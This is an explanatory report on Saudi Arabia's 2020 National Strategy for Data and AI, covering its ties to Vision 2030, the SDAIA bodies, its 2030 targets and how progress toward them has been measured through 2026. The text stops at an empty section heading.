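# Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI (2020)

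## Where did the strategy come from, and how does it fit into Vision 2030?

The National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI) is Saudi Arabia's plan to become one of the leading countries in data and artificial intelligence by 2030. A young government body, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), wrote the plan and launched it on 21 October 2020. The published text, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), is a 32-page document labelled "strategy narrative". It contains a vision, six objectives, numerical targets for 2030 and a short roadmap. The objectives cover the country's international standing, skills, regulation, investment, research, and the adoption of data and AI across the economy. Throughout, SDAIA justifies the plan by what it would do for Vision 2030, the much larger reform programme that has guided Saudi policy since 2016.

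### Vision 2030 and its programmes

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Vision 2030 to make the economy less dependent on oil, but the plan extends well beyond the economy. Its aims fall under three headings (a vibrant society, a thriving economy and an ambitious nation) and include increasing home ownership, foreign investment, life expectancy and the share of adults who exercise. These aims break down into 96 strategic objectives.

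The Vision Realization Programs, medium-term programmes that the government set up between 2016 and 2020, carry out most of the work. Each has its own field, such as health, housing or the financial sector, and is responsible for some of the objectives. The largest is the National Transformation Program, which deals mainly with how well government works. It has 34 of the 96 objectives, 313 initiatives and 78 indicators, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *National Transformation Program Publishes Annual Report for 2025*. Another, the Human Capability Development Program, covers education and training for the labour market.

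The government has merged some programmes over the years and closed others. It has also added national strategies, mostly since 2020. These are longer-term plans for a single sector or region. According to the *Vision 2030 Annual Report 2025*, the whole system had 1,290 initiatives, of which 225 were complete and 935 on track. Officials monitor the objectives with two levels of indicators and the initiatives with a third. Vision 2030 runs in three five-year phases, the last of which began in 2026.

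### SDAIA and the three bodies under it

Royal order A/471 created SDAIA on 30 August 2019, giving Saudi Arabia a single authority for data and AI. SDAIA's *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, a framework of professional standards, describes the authority as the national reference for regulating, developing and handling both. The crown prince chairs SDAIA, and Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi is its president. In the strategy, SDAIA listed its direct line to "the highest authority in the Kingdom" among Saudi Arabia's advantages and said that very few bodies elsewhere had such power. This is the agency's description of itself, but the access is real, since the crown prince also launched Vision 2030.

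In 2020 the authority was responsible for setting the national agenda for data and AI, coordinating work on it across government, and overseeing the three bodies beneath it.

The National Information Center ran the national data bank, a central store for the records of separate ministries and agencies, and its Estishraf unit analysed those records to help leaders make decisions. SDAIA wrote in October 2020 that the centre hosted all government data, but figures from that August suggest that most of the government's digital assets were still outside the data bank. *Saudi Arabia's king approves national artificial intelligence strategy* (Stone, 2020) quoted Al-Ghamdi as saying that the bank brought together more than 80 government datasets, or 30 per cent of the government's digital assets. *Saudi National Strategy for Data and AI Approved* (Malin) gave the same 30 per cent but reported more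 than 80 per cent of datasets, not more than 80 datasets. SDAIA was also building a government cloud at the time by merging 83 data centres that belonged to more than 40 public bodies.

The National Data Management Office set standards and policies for how public bodies handle data and pushed them to comply. In 2020 it was working on regulations for privacy and freedom of information, and it prioritized open data (government data that anyone may use).

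The National Center for AI was in charge of the AI side of the strategy. It was to coordinate research, develop AI systems and build expertise.

### Drafting, approval and launch

SDAIA spent about a year on the strategy. In March 2020, when the authority unveiled its brand identity, Al-Ghamdi spoke of an ambitious plan that would make better use of national resources and help create new sectors of the economy. Malin reported that SDAIA had already begun using AI to analyse government procedures, and that it initially estimated the opportunities it found could bring more than $10 billion in savings and extra revenue.

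King Salman's approval of the strategy became public on 9 August 2020, when the state-run Saudi Press Agency carried a statement by Al-Ghamdi. Middle East AI News noted in *Saudi approves national AI strategy; NEOM picks Bechtel for infrastructure* that SDAIA had released no details, and reporters could not read the strategy for another ten weeks. Some figures from those weeks deserve caution. Global Government Forum's *Saudi Arabia signs off on Artificial Intelligence policy* (2020) says the strategy was expected to add 500 billion riyals ($133 billion) to GDP by 2030. Malin cited a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI as a whole could contribute $135 billion to Saudi GDP in 2030. The two sums are so close that the first probably also describes AI in general rather than the strategy. The text SDAIA published in October contains no GDP forecast.

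SDAIA had planned to hold its first Global AI Summit in Riyadh on 14 and 15 September 2020. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the summit took place online instead, on 21 and 22 October, and that Al-Ghamdi presented the strategy on the opening day. Some later accounts place the summit in Riyadh without mentioning that it was virtual. SDAIA organised it with the secretariat for Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency that year. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Outlines Strategy to Become Global Leader in AI by 2030* (2020) notes that the summit was part of a conference programme honouring the presidency. The strategy therefore had an international audience from the first day.

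### What ties the strategy to Vision 2030

SDAIA wrote that the work up to 2030 would focus on making the most of data and AI to achieve the objectives of Vision 2030, and on a few specialised areas. Building an AI industry able to compete and export would come after 2030. Vision 2030's new cities and other very large building projects, including NEOM on the Red Sea, were to be places where companies and researchers could test AI systems. The strategy therefore began as a plan to support Vision 2030, although its targets for investment and start-ups are aimed further ahead.

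In August 2020, Al-Ghamdi said the strategy had a key role in achieving 66 of the kingdom's goals, all "directly or indirectly" related to data and AI, according to Argaam's *King Salman approves policy on data, artificial intelligence* (2020). That is 69 per cent of Vision 2030's 96 strategic objectives. He was very likely referring to those 96, because SDAIA has since linked AI to 70 per cent of Vision 2030's goals, according to Bawaba AI's *Artificial intelligence is linked to 70% of our goals*.

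Al-Ghamdi's statement, as Argaam reported it, does not define "indirectly", and the strategy neither gives the number nor lists the 66 goals, so the claim is hard to test. Most of what a modern state does involves digital services, and on a loose reading almost any objective would qualify. For example, Saudi Vision 2030 attributes the growing number of foreigners who come for Umrah, the pilgrimage to Mecca that Muslims can make at any time of year, partly to simpler online applications and bookings. An objective about pilgrims could then count as one that depends indirectly on data. The figure is best read as a sign of how widely SDAIA expected to work across government, not as a measure of how much of Vision 2030 would fail without AI.

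Al-Ghamdi claimed a contribution to 66 goals that other parts of government also pursue, but later accounts have expanded that claim. Stone mistook the 66 for SDAIA's own goals, all about AI and data. Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* (2025), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopedia, lists them among the strategy's own aims for 2030.

Vision 2030 also shaped the choice of sectors. SDAIA picked five in which to promote data and AI first: education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility. It said it based the choice on the strategies of Vision 2030 and the Vision Realization Programs, Saudi GDP and budget reports, and what it called AI thought leadership reports. Elsewhere in the document, it promised to select sectors for detailed plans by their digital maturity, their fit with Vision 2030 and the effect it expected from AI. Only Vision 2030 appears in both sets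 of criteria. SDAIA published no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close the choice was or which sectors lost out. Still, the five sectors closely match the structure of Vision 2030. Health and education each have a delivery programme, the National Transformation Program covers government, and energy belongs to the programme for industry and logistics. Mobility has had a national transport and logistics strategy since 2021.

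The strategy and Vision 2030 overlap in training. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI* (2026), a Saudi Press Agency text, presents SDAIA's courses as a contribution to Vision 2030's Human Capability Development Program. The strategy also has skills targets, so one person who finishes a course can count towards both plans. This overlap is legitimate because SDAIA meant the strategy to serve Vision 2030, but it makes it difficult to say which plan produced the result. The agency's text credits Vision 2030 and its programme without naming the strategy.

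Given all these ties, one would expect to find the strategy in Vision 2030's own accounts. It is missing from the most obvious places. The appendix to the annual report for 2025 has entries for twelve national strategies:

- mining
- official statistics
- real estate
- the labour market
- transport and logistics
- the Asir region
- investment
- gaming and esports
- industry
- biotechnology
- the non-profit sector
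- privatization

NSDAI is not among them, nor is it in a shorter timeline of ten strategies near the front of the report. The performance pages have no indicators for the strategy or for AI in general. The closest are two United Nations measures, one of online government services and one of citizens' participation through digital channels. AI does appear in the report's chronicle of 2025, which lists the launch of HUMAIN, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the country's first place in the Middle East and North Africa in an index of governments' readiness for AI.

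The omission does not mean that the government has dropped the strategy. The two lists do not match each other (the strategy for official statistics is in the appendix but not in the timeline), and officials were still citing NSDAI well into 2026. The omission matters because readers cannot use Saudi Vision 2030 to track the strategy's targets. For each of its own indicators, Saudi Vision 2030 gives a starting value, the latest reading, an interim target and a 2030 target, even when the indicator has fallen short, as with foreign direct investment, which was 2.8 per cent of GDP in 2025 against a target of 3.4 per cent. Anyone who wants to know how the strategy's targets stand has to rely on SDAIA's announcements and international rankings.

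### The strategy's standing in 2026

On 10 March 2026 the cabinet, meeting virtually under the crown prince, named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence (Argaam, *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'*, 2026). The decision raised AI's profile but did not change the strategy. SDAIA then issued guidelines for ministries, companies, charities and individuals. Leaders MENA called these a "unified national roadmap" in *SDAIA Issues AI 2026 Guidelines to Strengthen National Alignment* (2026), but as described there they amount to a plan for a public campaign, with aims for the year, key messages for different audiences and rules for using the official visual identity.

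SDAIA does not appear to have published a revised strategy or a successor. An official account of the cabinet's decision, Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030* (2026), still describes a strategy with the six pillars of 2020. But a month earlier, at the AI Impact Summit in India in February, Al-Ghamdi spoke of a comprehensive strategy with three pillars, which Okaz (2026) reported as people, a national AI ecosystem and governance. He named no new document, and the three pillars look more like a way to organize a speech than a new plan.

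New policy documents add rules and duties around the strategy without replacing it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes a draft AI-First Policy, a Responsible AI Policy and a national framework for managing AI risks. The draft AI-First Policy, on which SDAIA consulted the public, would make adopting AI a top priority for government bodies. The law firm Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* describes the risk framework as supporting both Vision 2030 and the national data and AI strategy.

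SDAIA originally scheduled the next strategy for after 2030, but the last execution phase in the 2020 roadmap ended in 2025. For the remaining years to 2030, the strategy has targets and a general aim of building strength in a few specialised areas, but no published timetable for achieving them.

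## What does the strategy commit Saudi Arabia to?

SDAIA promised nine results by 2030 and fifteen streams of work to achieve them. The published text, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), gives numbers for eight of the nine results. It includes no budget and describes most of the streams in a single line each.

The streams fall under six dimensions: ambition, skills, policies and regulations, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem. Their English initials spell ASPIRE. Access Partnership's *Introducing Saudi Arabia’s National Strategy for Data and AI*, a launch-day note by an advisory firm, reported this as the strategy's nickname. The strategy's own list should take precedence over the note's, which has partnerships for the P and regulation for the R and so omits research.

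### The six dimensions and their measures

The Ambition part of the strategy has one stream, a programme of international initiatives and partnerships meant to make Saudi Arabia a global hub for data and AI. Its main concrete measure was the Global AI Summit, which SDAIA planned to hold every year.

To build skills, SDAIA divided workers into three groups, each with its own stream. Specialists are graduates in data and AI, experts are specialists committed to innovation work, and the general workforce is everyone else, who need only basic data and AI literacy. The measures include data and AI tracks in schools and universities, scholarships, professional training and a certification programme with several tiers. SDAIA expected a shortage of skilled people because governments and companies everywhere were competing for the same data scientists and programmers. It wanted to recruit abroad but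 said it was crucial to train Saudis and give them reasons to stay. In 2020 the country was starting from a modest base of AI lessons in selected private schools, some boot camps, and machine-learning courses that the communications ministry had designed for the school curriculum.

The three streams for policies and regulations cover rules for data and AI, incentives for companies, and immigration policies to attract foreign specialists. SDAIA's stated aim was "the most welcoming legislation" for businesses and talent. This dimension also contains the plan's most specific promise, open data by default. Government bodies would publish all their data unless doing so compromised security, data protection or privacy. Between 2020 and 2025, public bodies would start recording data in a standard, readable format, and selected ministries and agencies would publish the first datasets to test whether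 outside organisations used them. The rule would extend to the whole government from 2025, with no date for completion.

Six days after the launch, Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an analysis for businesses, pointed out that SDAIA's interim regulations on data governance already covered the same topics as the promised framework, namely classification, sharing, open data and freedom of information. The consultancy took the promise as a sign that SDAIA would refine the interim rules over the following months and years.

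For investment, SDAIA planned one or more funds and a support programme to help investors screen projects, write business plans and navigate Saudi regulation. According to SDAIA's Arabic edition of the strategy, the funds would share the risk of private projects with investors or support the projects' revenues. The English edition's wording, "reducing the risk of subsidizing returns", makes little sense. SDAIA did not say how large the funds would be or who would pay for them.

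The strategy's work on research and innovation has two streams. The first would raise the quality of research in universities and research centres and help bring the results to market. The second would turn new cities into test beds for AI. Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, the official press release, named NEOM and Qiddiya, an entertainment city, as sites. SDAIA meant to test policies and regulations there as well as algorithms and applications. This plan is unusual and depends heavily on the cities being built on schedule.

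The ecosystem dimension is about getting people and organisations to use data and AI. It has four streams, more than any other:

- a data and AI plan for each priority sector
- AI platforms open to individuals and small businesses, which SDAIA would provide through partnerships with major companies
- smart cities
- chief data officers in government bodies, to improve how those bodies manage data and use AI

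### The five priority sectors

SDAIA set a few aims for each of the five sectors. In education, it wanted schools and universities to meet employers' needs. It hoped for a more efficient public sector, and for a health system with wider access, more preventive care and enough capacity for growing demand. In energy, it aimed to increase capacity and efficiency and develop related industries. In mobility, it wanted a regional transport hub, smart-city transport and safer roads.

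None of these aims has a numerical target or a deadline. SDAIA left the detail to the sector plans, which did not yet exist in October 2020, so a hospital or a power company mainly learned from the strategy that a later document would follow. Albright Stonebridge Group expected the sector plans to contain more concrete initiatives, regulations and goals, and advised companies to talk to officials before the plans came out. It compared the approach to that of the National Cybersecurity Authority, which was adding sector-specific rules to its general ones.

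### The targets for 2030

SDAIA listed its nine targets in the same order as the dimensions, so they are easy to match even though it did not group them by dimension.

| Dimension | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Skills | About 40% of the total workforce trained in basic data and AI literacy |
| Skills | About 15,000 local data and AI specialists in the workforce |
| Skills | About 5,000 data and AI experts |
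| Policies and regulations | A place among the top 10 countries in an open data index |
| Policies and regulations | "High maturity" of legislation |
| Investment | About 30 billion riyals ($8 billion) of cumulative foreign direct investment |
| Investment | About 45 billion riyals ($12 billion) of cumulative local investment |
| Research and innovation | A place among the top 20 countries for peer-reviewed data and AI publications |
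| Ecosystem | About 300 data and AI start-ups |

The two figures most people quote, 20,000 people and 75 billion riyals ($20 billion), are totals. The first is the 15,000 specialists plus the 5,000 experts, and the second is the 30 billion riyals plus the 45 billion.

SDAIA defined experts as specialists who do innovation work, so a reader could count the 5,000 experts among the 15,000 specialists. Al-Ghamdi ruled that out at the launch by giving the total as 20,000, but he also changed what the number measures. *MBS calls on all dreamers to join KSA to shape the future* (Alyusuf, 2020) quotes him as saying that the country aimed "to train" 20,000 specialists and experts, whereas the published target for specialists is a number of people in the workforce. Someone who completes a course and then moves abroad or changes career counts towards the goal in the speech but not towards the published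 one. This difference matters for any later claim of success because training figures are far easier to produce than employment figures.

Press reports further blurred the distinction between experts and specialists. Al Amir, in *Saudi Arabia launches national AI strategy*, called all 20,000 people experts, while Sharma, in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*, called them all specialists. By the published numbers, only a quarter would be experts.

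The $20 billion includes government money. SDAIA wrote that the total would cover foreign and domestic investment, with the domestic part coming from both the government and private investors. Albright Stonebridge Group read it the same way. Because SDAIA set no minimum for private investment, the state could in principle supply all 45 billion riyals of the domestic part, so reaching the target would not show that private investors had found Saudi AI attractive. The other 30 billion riyals would have to come from foreign investors.

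SDAIA also did not define an investment in data and AI. It cited the government's multibillion-dollar investments in Tesla, Uber, SoftBank and Virgin Group as evidence of the country's commitment to the field. These are holdings in foreign companies, so they could not count as foreign investment in Saudi Arabia, but they show how broadly SDAIA used the term. If a stake in a carmaker or a taxi app is an AI investment, much ordinary technology spending could also qualify. The targets are cumulative, but SDAIA did not give a starting year.

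### The top-15 goal

The best-known goal associated with the strategy is for Saudi Arabia to be among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, but neither the English nor the Arabic edition contains it. Al-Ghamdi stated this goal in his launch speech, which he gave on behalf of the crown prince.

Reporters had no reason to treat it differently from the rest. Argaam listed it on launch day beside the targets for open data and research papers. Malin's *$20 billion investment target set for Saudi national AI strategy* placed it under ambition, the one dimension for which SDAIA had published no target. It has since become part of the standard account, and both Saudipedia and Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves*, a later overview of the Saudi technology sector, include it among the strategy's targets.

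The goal has authority because of who announced it and in whose name, but it lacks a definition. Al-Ghamdi named no ranking, at least in the published reports of the speech, and a country's rank depends on what an index measures. Access Partnership described the goal as a top-15 place in "the development and application of AI", but many rankings also count factors such as talent, government policy or investment. Saudi officials have since often cited Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. Choosing an index after setting the goal means officials could pick one that ranks the country highly.

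Within a year, another SDAIA official gave different numbers. Arab News' *SDAIA aims to put Saudi in global top 10 for data and AI* (2021) reports that Mishari Almishari, head of the authority's strategy office, told a conference that the country planned to be in the top 10 for data and AI. He also spoke of 25,000 specialists in training and 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion) of investment. The strategy itself had probably not changed. The 20 billion looks like the original $20 billion with the wrong currency, the top 10 may come from the open data target, and later accounts return to the 2020 figures.

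### What the targets leave undefined

As with the top-15 goal, SDAIA did not name the index for the open data target in either language, and the choice of index can decide whether the target is met. Saudi Gazette (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia came 41st in the 2024 Open Data Inventory, which rates the coverage and openness of official data, while TRENDS MENA's *Saudi Arabia strengthens global leadership in open data* put it first in the Open Government Data Index for the same year. The first ranking is far short of the target, while the second passes it six years early.

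The target for legislation is even vaguer. "High maturity" suggests a level on a scale, but SDAIA did not provide one. In the Arabic edition, the target is to achieve great progress in legislative aspects. A country could do that and still have immature laws, and almost any new data law would satisfy the wording.

SDAIA wrote that it wanted more high-quality research papers, but the publications target does not specify whether the ranking should count papers, citations or something else. A country can rise in a ranking that counts papers without producing much research that others use. For the literacy target, SDAIA did not say how much training makes a worker literate in data and AI. It set the target at 40 per cent of the total workforce, but described the matching stream as being for the *national* workforce and students, a very different group in a country with many foreign workers.

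The most surprising omission is a target for the share of companies, hospitals or ministries that should be using AI by 2030. The purpose of the ecosystem dimension is to get the public and private sectors to use data and AI, and SDAIA called this a key factor in the success of such strategies. The dimension's only numerical target is 300 start-ups, which doesn't measure adoption. Start-ups mostly sell AI, and a country could have 300 of them with few local customers.

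SDAIA also published no baselines for how many specialists or start-ups Saudi Arabia had in 2020, or how much had already been invested, so a reader cannot tell whether 15,000 specialists would mean doubling the number or multiplying it by ten. It published no interim targets for 2025 either. SDAIA did promise to track progress on each of the six objectives during execution with "a wide range of KPIs" (key performance indicators). Its internal plans may contain better definitions, but the public commitment is no more precise than the list above.

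### Two timetables

The strategy has two timetables of different lengths. The longer one describes what kind of AI country Saudi Arabia should be at each stage:

- **National enabler:** data and AI serve the urgent needs of Vision 2030, with 2025 as the date for addressing national priorities.
- **Specialist:** by 2030, the country builds the foundations for a competitive advantage in a few niche areas.
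- **Industry leader:** after 2030, it competes internationally as a leading user and exporter of data and AI.

SDAIA never named the niche areas, but its list of national advantages includes some obvious candidates, such as the scale of the energy sector and the world's roughly 420 million Arabic speakers.

In the strategy's final stage, after 2030, Saudi Arabia is meant to become a leading economy in data and AI. The launch publicity on Business Wire instead gave the aim as becoming one of the leading AI and data-driven economies by 2030, and Sharma repeated this. The earlier date makes SDAIA's plan sound considerably bolder than it is.

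The shorter timetable, for carrying out the initiatives, runs from 2020 to 2025. SDAIA set aside 2020 for writing the strategy and working out the streams, and 2021 for testing initiatives. It planned to start more of them in 2022 and 2023, then speed up work across the country in 2024 and 2025.

The calendar covers only the years when data and AI were to serve national needs, and it ends just as the specialist stage should begin. This affects open data by default most, because its roll-out across government starts in the calendar's final year.

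### Ethics, privacy and risk

SDAIA discussed the dangers of AI in a few scattered sentences. It listed data protection, automation and cybersecurity in parentheses as emerging challenges, and noted elsewhere that AI would disrupt the workforce. It promised that every initiative would follow the best ethical standards available and regulation would cover the ethical use of AI. It also expected researchers in the new cities to work on ethical frameworks. None of the fifteen streams is devoted to ethics or risk, and none of the nine targets measures either. The closest is the regulatory framework stream, which was to include the use of AI.

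Privacy gets somewhat more attention because open data depends on it. SDAIA acknowledged that publishing government data by default would require strong data protection rules, and it promised an ethical framework to guide its privacy standards. It argued that the framework would benefit society as well as businesses and investors, who need stable rules. SDAIA presented its central store of government data only as an advantage and did not discuss the harm a leak or misuse could cause with so much information in one place. It did not mention bias or surveillance, and it discussed safety only in relation to roads.

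Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches strategy to become global AI leader* (2020) quoted Al-Ghamdi as saying at the launch summit that there had been "an overly negative debate on the risks and dangers of AI". He wanted a more positive view that stressed the benefits of using the technology responsibly. Access Partnership welcomed the strategy but thought the country needed clear principles for the ethical use of AI and a national law on personal data. In October 2020, Saudi Arabia had policies on data but no such law.

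## How is progress measured, and which targets have been met?

Saudi Arabia has met its top-15 goal and its research target on at least one international ranking each. It meets the open data target in one ranking but falls far short in another. SDAIA has trained about 72 per cent of the 20,000 specialists and experts it wanted by 2030, although the published target for specialists referred to people in the workforce rather than people trained. Whether the investment target has been met depends on what is counted, and no current public count of start-ups appears to exist.

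SDAIA does not appear to have published a scorecard for the strategy, so progress has to be pieced together from several sources. SDAIA mainly reports its own activity, such as how many people take its courses, and does not explain how it calculates the totals. Vision 2030's annual reports do not track the strategy, and press accounts disagree on how many Vision 2030 indicators met their targets. Zawya's *Saudi Vision 2030 enters final phase* reported that 93 per cent met or exceeded their targets for 2025, while Arab News' *Saudi annual Vision 2030 report shows most indicators achieve targets* (2026) counted 309 of 390, or 79 per cent. The higher figure probably includes indicators that came close. International rankings come from outside the government, but Saudi officials choose which results to publicise.

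### Skilled people

Al Riyadh Daily reported that SDAIA had trained 14,495 specialists and experts by June 2026. An official account from March listed more than 11,000 trained specialists. Either SDAIA trained some 3,000 people in three months or the earlier figure left out the experts. The June total combines the two groups, so it can't be compared directly with the separate targets of 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts.

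A count of people trained includes people who never work in the field and can miss some who do. It probably leaves out an engineer who learned machine learning at a foreign university and now works for a Saudi bank, although the published target would include that person. The number of specialists in the workforce could therefore be well above or below SDAIA's figure.

Other evidence on employment is encouraging but indirect. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026) puts the technology workforce at about 426,000, up from 150,000 in 2018, but most technology workers are not data or AI specialists. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race* reported that Saudi Arabia came third for AI hiring, after India and Brazil, in the 2025 edition of Stanford University's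 AI Index (unrelated to the Global AI Index), with a score of 28.7 per cent. The score measures how far AI hiring outpaced hiring in general, so a country with few AI jobs to begin with can score highly.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index ranked Saudi Arabia fourth for net migration of AI talent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. More AI professionals were arriving than leaving, which helps employers, but the strategy's target is for local specialists.

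The literacy target is much further off. SDAIA reported 1,563,983 beneficiaries of its training programmes by June 2026, all of them citizens. Small and medium-sized firms alone employ 8.8 million people, according to Arab News, so 40 per cent of the workforce is more than 3.5 million. Even if every beneficiary had a job, they would make up less than 18 per cent of the workforce. Many may not have jobs, since more than a million of them came through SAMAI, a programme for the general public. SDAIA's description of the training stream implies that the target covers only Saudi workers, in which case SDAIA would be much closer to meeting it.

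### Investment and start-ups

The official figure most comparable to the strategy's $20 billion investment target is the $9.1 billion in funding for AI companies that Al Riyadh Daily reported in March 2026. This is 46 per cent of the target, but the newspaper did not report when the companies received the money or who provided it.

Other totals are very different. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a figure for AI and technology together, and the ministry's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) gives one for data centres and digital infrastructure. Stanford's estimate, as Middle East AI News reported it, covers private AI investment in a single year.

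| What the figure covers | Amount | Main difference from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for AI companies | $9.1 billion | May leave out spending by government and other companies |
| AI and technology investments | Over 24 billion riyals ($6.4 billion) | Includes technology other than AI |
| Data centres and digital infrastructure | Over 56.2 billion riyals ($15 billion) | Includes infrastructure with other uses |
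| Private AI investment in 2025 | $2.03 billion | One year only, with no government money |

These sums probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. If all data-centre spending counts as AI investment, the country is three quarters of the way to its target. At the rate of private investment that Stanford found for 2025, reaching $20 billion would take almost ten years.

None of the figures separates foreign from domestic money, so the target of 30 billion riyals in foreign direct investment is impossible to check. The target is ambitious, because it equals about a tenth of the stock of foreign direct investment in the whole Saudi economy, which was 293.3 billion riyals in 2025.

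Evidence on the target of 300 start-ups is even weaker. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations* (2025) mentions more than 50 accreditation certificates for Saudi AI companies with products in the priority sectors, and an accelerator, Gaia, that helps new firms launch. The number of certificates doesn't show how many start-ups exist, because one company could hold several and many start-ups may have none.

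### Research and open data

The available data match the research target more closely. The strategy's target was to rank in the top 20 by 2030. Communicate's *Saudi Arabia ranks 15th globally for AI research papers* (2025) reported that the country ranked 15th in the world for its number of AI publications, with 29,639, in the Global AI Competitiveness Index. On this measure, Saudi Arabia met the target five years early. However, the ranking is based on the number of papers, and SDAIA also wanted to improve their quality.

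The two rankings for 2024 put the country 41st and first for open data, so the result is still unclear. Progress is easier to see in data sharing within government. SDAIA has connected more than 430 government systems to a National Data Lake. It also runs a platform that lets more than 60 public bodies combine data while keeping it in their own systems. According to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, the World Bank presented this platform as a model for other countries in its *World Development Report 2026*. Such a platform can improve public services, but its data is open only if the public can use it.

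### Laws and guidelines

Saudi Arabia has filled its largest legal gap of 2020, the lack of a data protection law. The government issued the Personal Data Protection Law in 2021, amended it in 2023 and brought it into force that September, giving organisations a further year to comply. SDAIA supervises the law and also published draft AI ethics principles for consultation in 2022.

In April 2026, SDAIA followed these with a National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework. It covers every public and private organisation in the country, but the law firm Gowling WLG describes it as a practical guide, without performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. The firm expects the framework's principles to influence future enforcement and liability decisions.

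Under the framework, an organisation first describes its AI system and lists what could go wrong, such as biased results, data leaks or people relying on the system too much. It then rates the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic. The organisation decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk, and keeps monitoring the system after launch.

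SDAIA's worked example is a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft internal reports. The example has eight risks, all rated medium, even though a person checks every output and no sensitive data is involved. A weakness of the scoring is that a catastrophic harm with less than a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year scores only 4, the same as a near-certain harm of low impact, and both count as medium.

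SDAIA never defined "high maturity" of legislation, so whether Saudi Arabia has reached it is a matter of judgement. The nearest outside measure is the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which assesses how ready governments are to use AI and covers law only in part. Saudi Arabia ranked seventh in the world for governance, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st in MENA in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2025). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* reported that Abdullah Al-Khodairi, who heads SDAIA's strategy office, credited the country's progress to a "whole-of-government approach" and the direction set by the national strategy.

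### Use of AI

The strategy has no target for how many organisations should use AI, but the General Authority for Statistics found that 27.6 per cent of Saudi businesses used it in 2024, according to Oxford Business Group. The share was 52.8 per cent in information and communications technology, 44.7 per cent in finance and insurance, and 42.1 per cent in education, one of the strategy's priority sectors. Arts and entertainment had the lowest rate, at 20 per cent. These figures count every business that uses AI, however little it relies on it.

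Surveys of workers give much higher figures. In Stanford's 2026 report, more than 80 per cent of Saudi employees said they regularly used AI at work. The business and worker figures could both be right, because the business figure is older, large firms employ more people than small ones, and employees can use a chatbot that their employer has never adopted.

Government workers also report heavy use. The research consultancy Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia leads world in public sector AI adoption* reported that Saudi Arabia came first, with about two thirds of respondents using AI every day. About 84 per cent had received training, but half said it focused more on compliance than on practical skills. The headline overstates a ranking of ten countries, and the survey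 measured public servants' accounts of their work rather than whether services had improved.

### The Global AI Index and the top-15 goal

Saudi officials most often cite Tortoise Media's Global AI Index to measure progress toward the goal of joining the top 15. Saudi Arabia was 22nd in 2020, up from 29th a year earlier, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads Arab world in global AI index* (2020). By 2023 it had fallen to 31st, even though it ranked first for government strategy, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Ranks 1st in Government Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* reported. It rose to 14th in 2024.

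The ranks in the index's seven categories show where the improvement came from. The table combines 2020 results from Argaam with 2024 results from EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world*.

| Category | Rank in 2020 | Rank in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 46 | 60 |
| Infrastructure | 22 | 29 |
| Operating environment (regulation and public opinion) | 9 | 41 |
| Research | 12 | 42 |
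| Development | 25 | 26 |
| Government strategy | 2 | 1 |
| Commercial | 46 | 7 |
| **Overall** | **22** | **14** |

Saudi Arabia's rank fell in five of the seven categories and rose in the other two, government strategy and commercial, which together form the investment part of the index. The comparison is rough because Tortoise changed its indicators and added countries. The 2024 edition covered 83 countries, up from 62 the year before, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*. The added countries could explain a drop of a few places, but are unlikely to explain the fall from 12th to 42nd in research.

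In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy, makes major progress* (2024), Joe White, who co-wrote the index, attributed the 2024 jump mostly to the Saudi government's announcement that it would invest $40 billion in AI. His co-author Serena Cesareo said it was still unclear where the government wanted to direct the money. The announcement, for twice the strategy's whole investment target for 2030, raised the country's score before anyone could see what the money would buy. The 2024 rank is therefore weak evidence that the strategy had made Saudi Arabia better at AI, especially as the country came 60th for talent, the area where SDAIA had been most active.

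The 14th place that officials cite for 2025 comes from a new edition of the Global AI Index, which Tortoise now publishes with the British newspaper The Observer. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* identifies it as the sixth edition. It covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators, down from 122. Taiwan News lists Saudi Arabia 14th, just ahead of Finland and Taiwan. The United Arab Emirates, which Saudi Arabia had overtaken in 2024, climbed from 20th to 10th.

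Saudi Arabia has met the top-15 goal by one place in two successive editions. Since the goal is for 2030, the country still has to hold that position.

### Third place and other rankings

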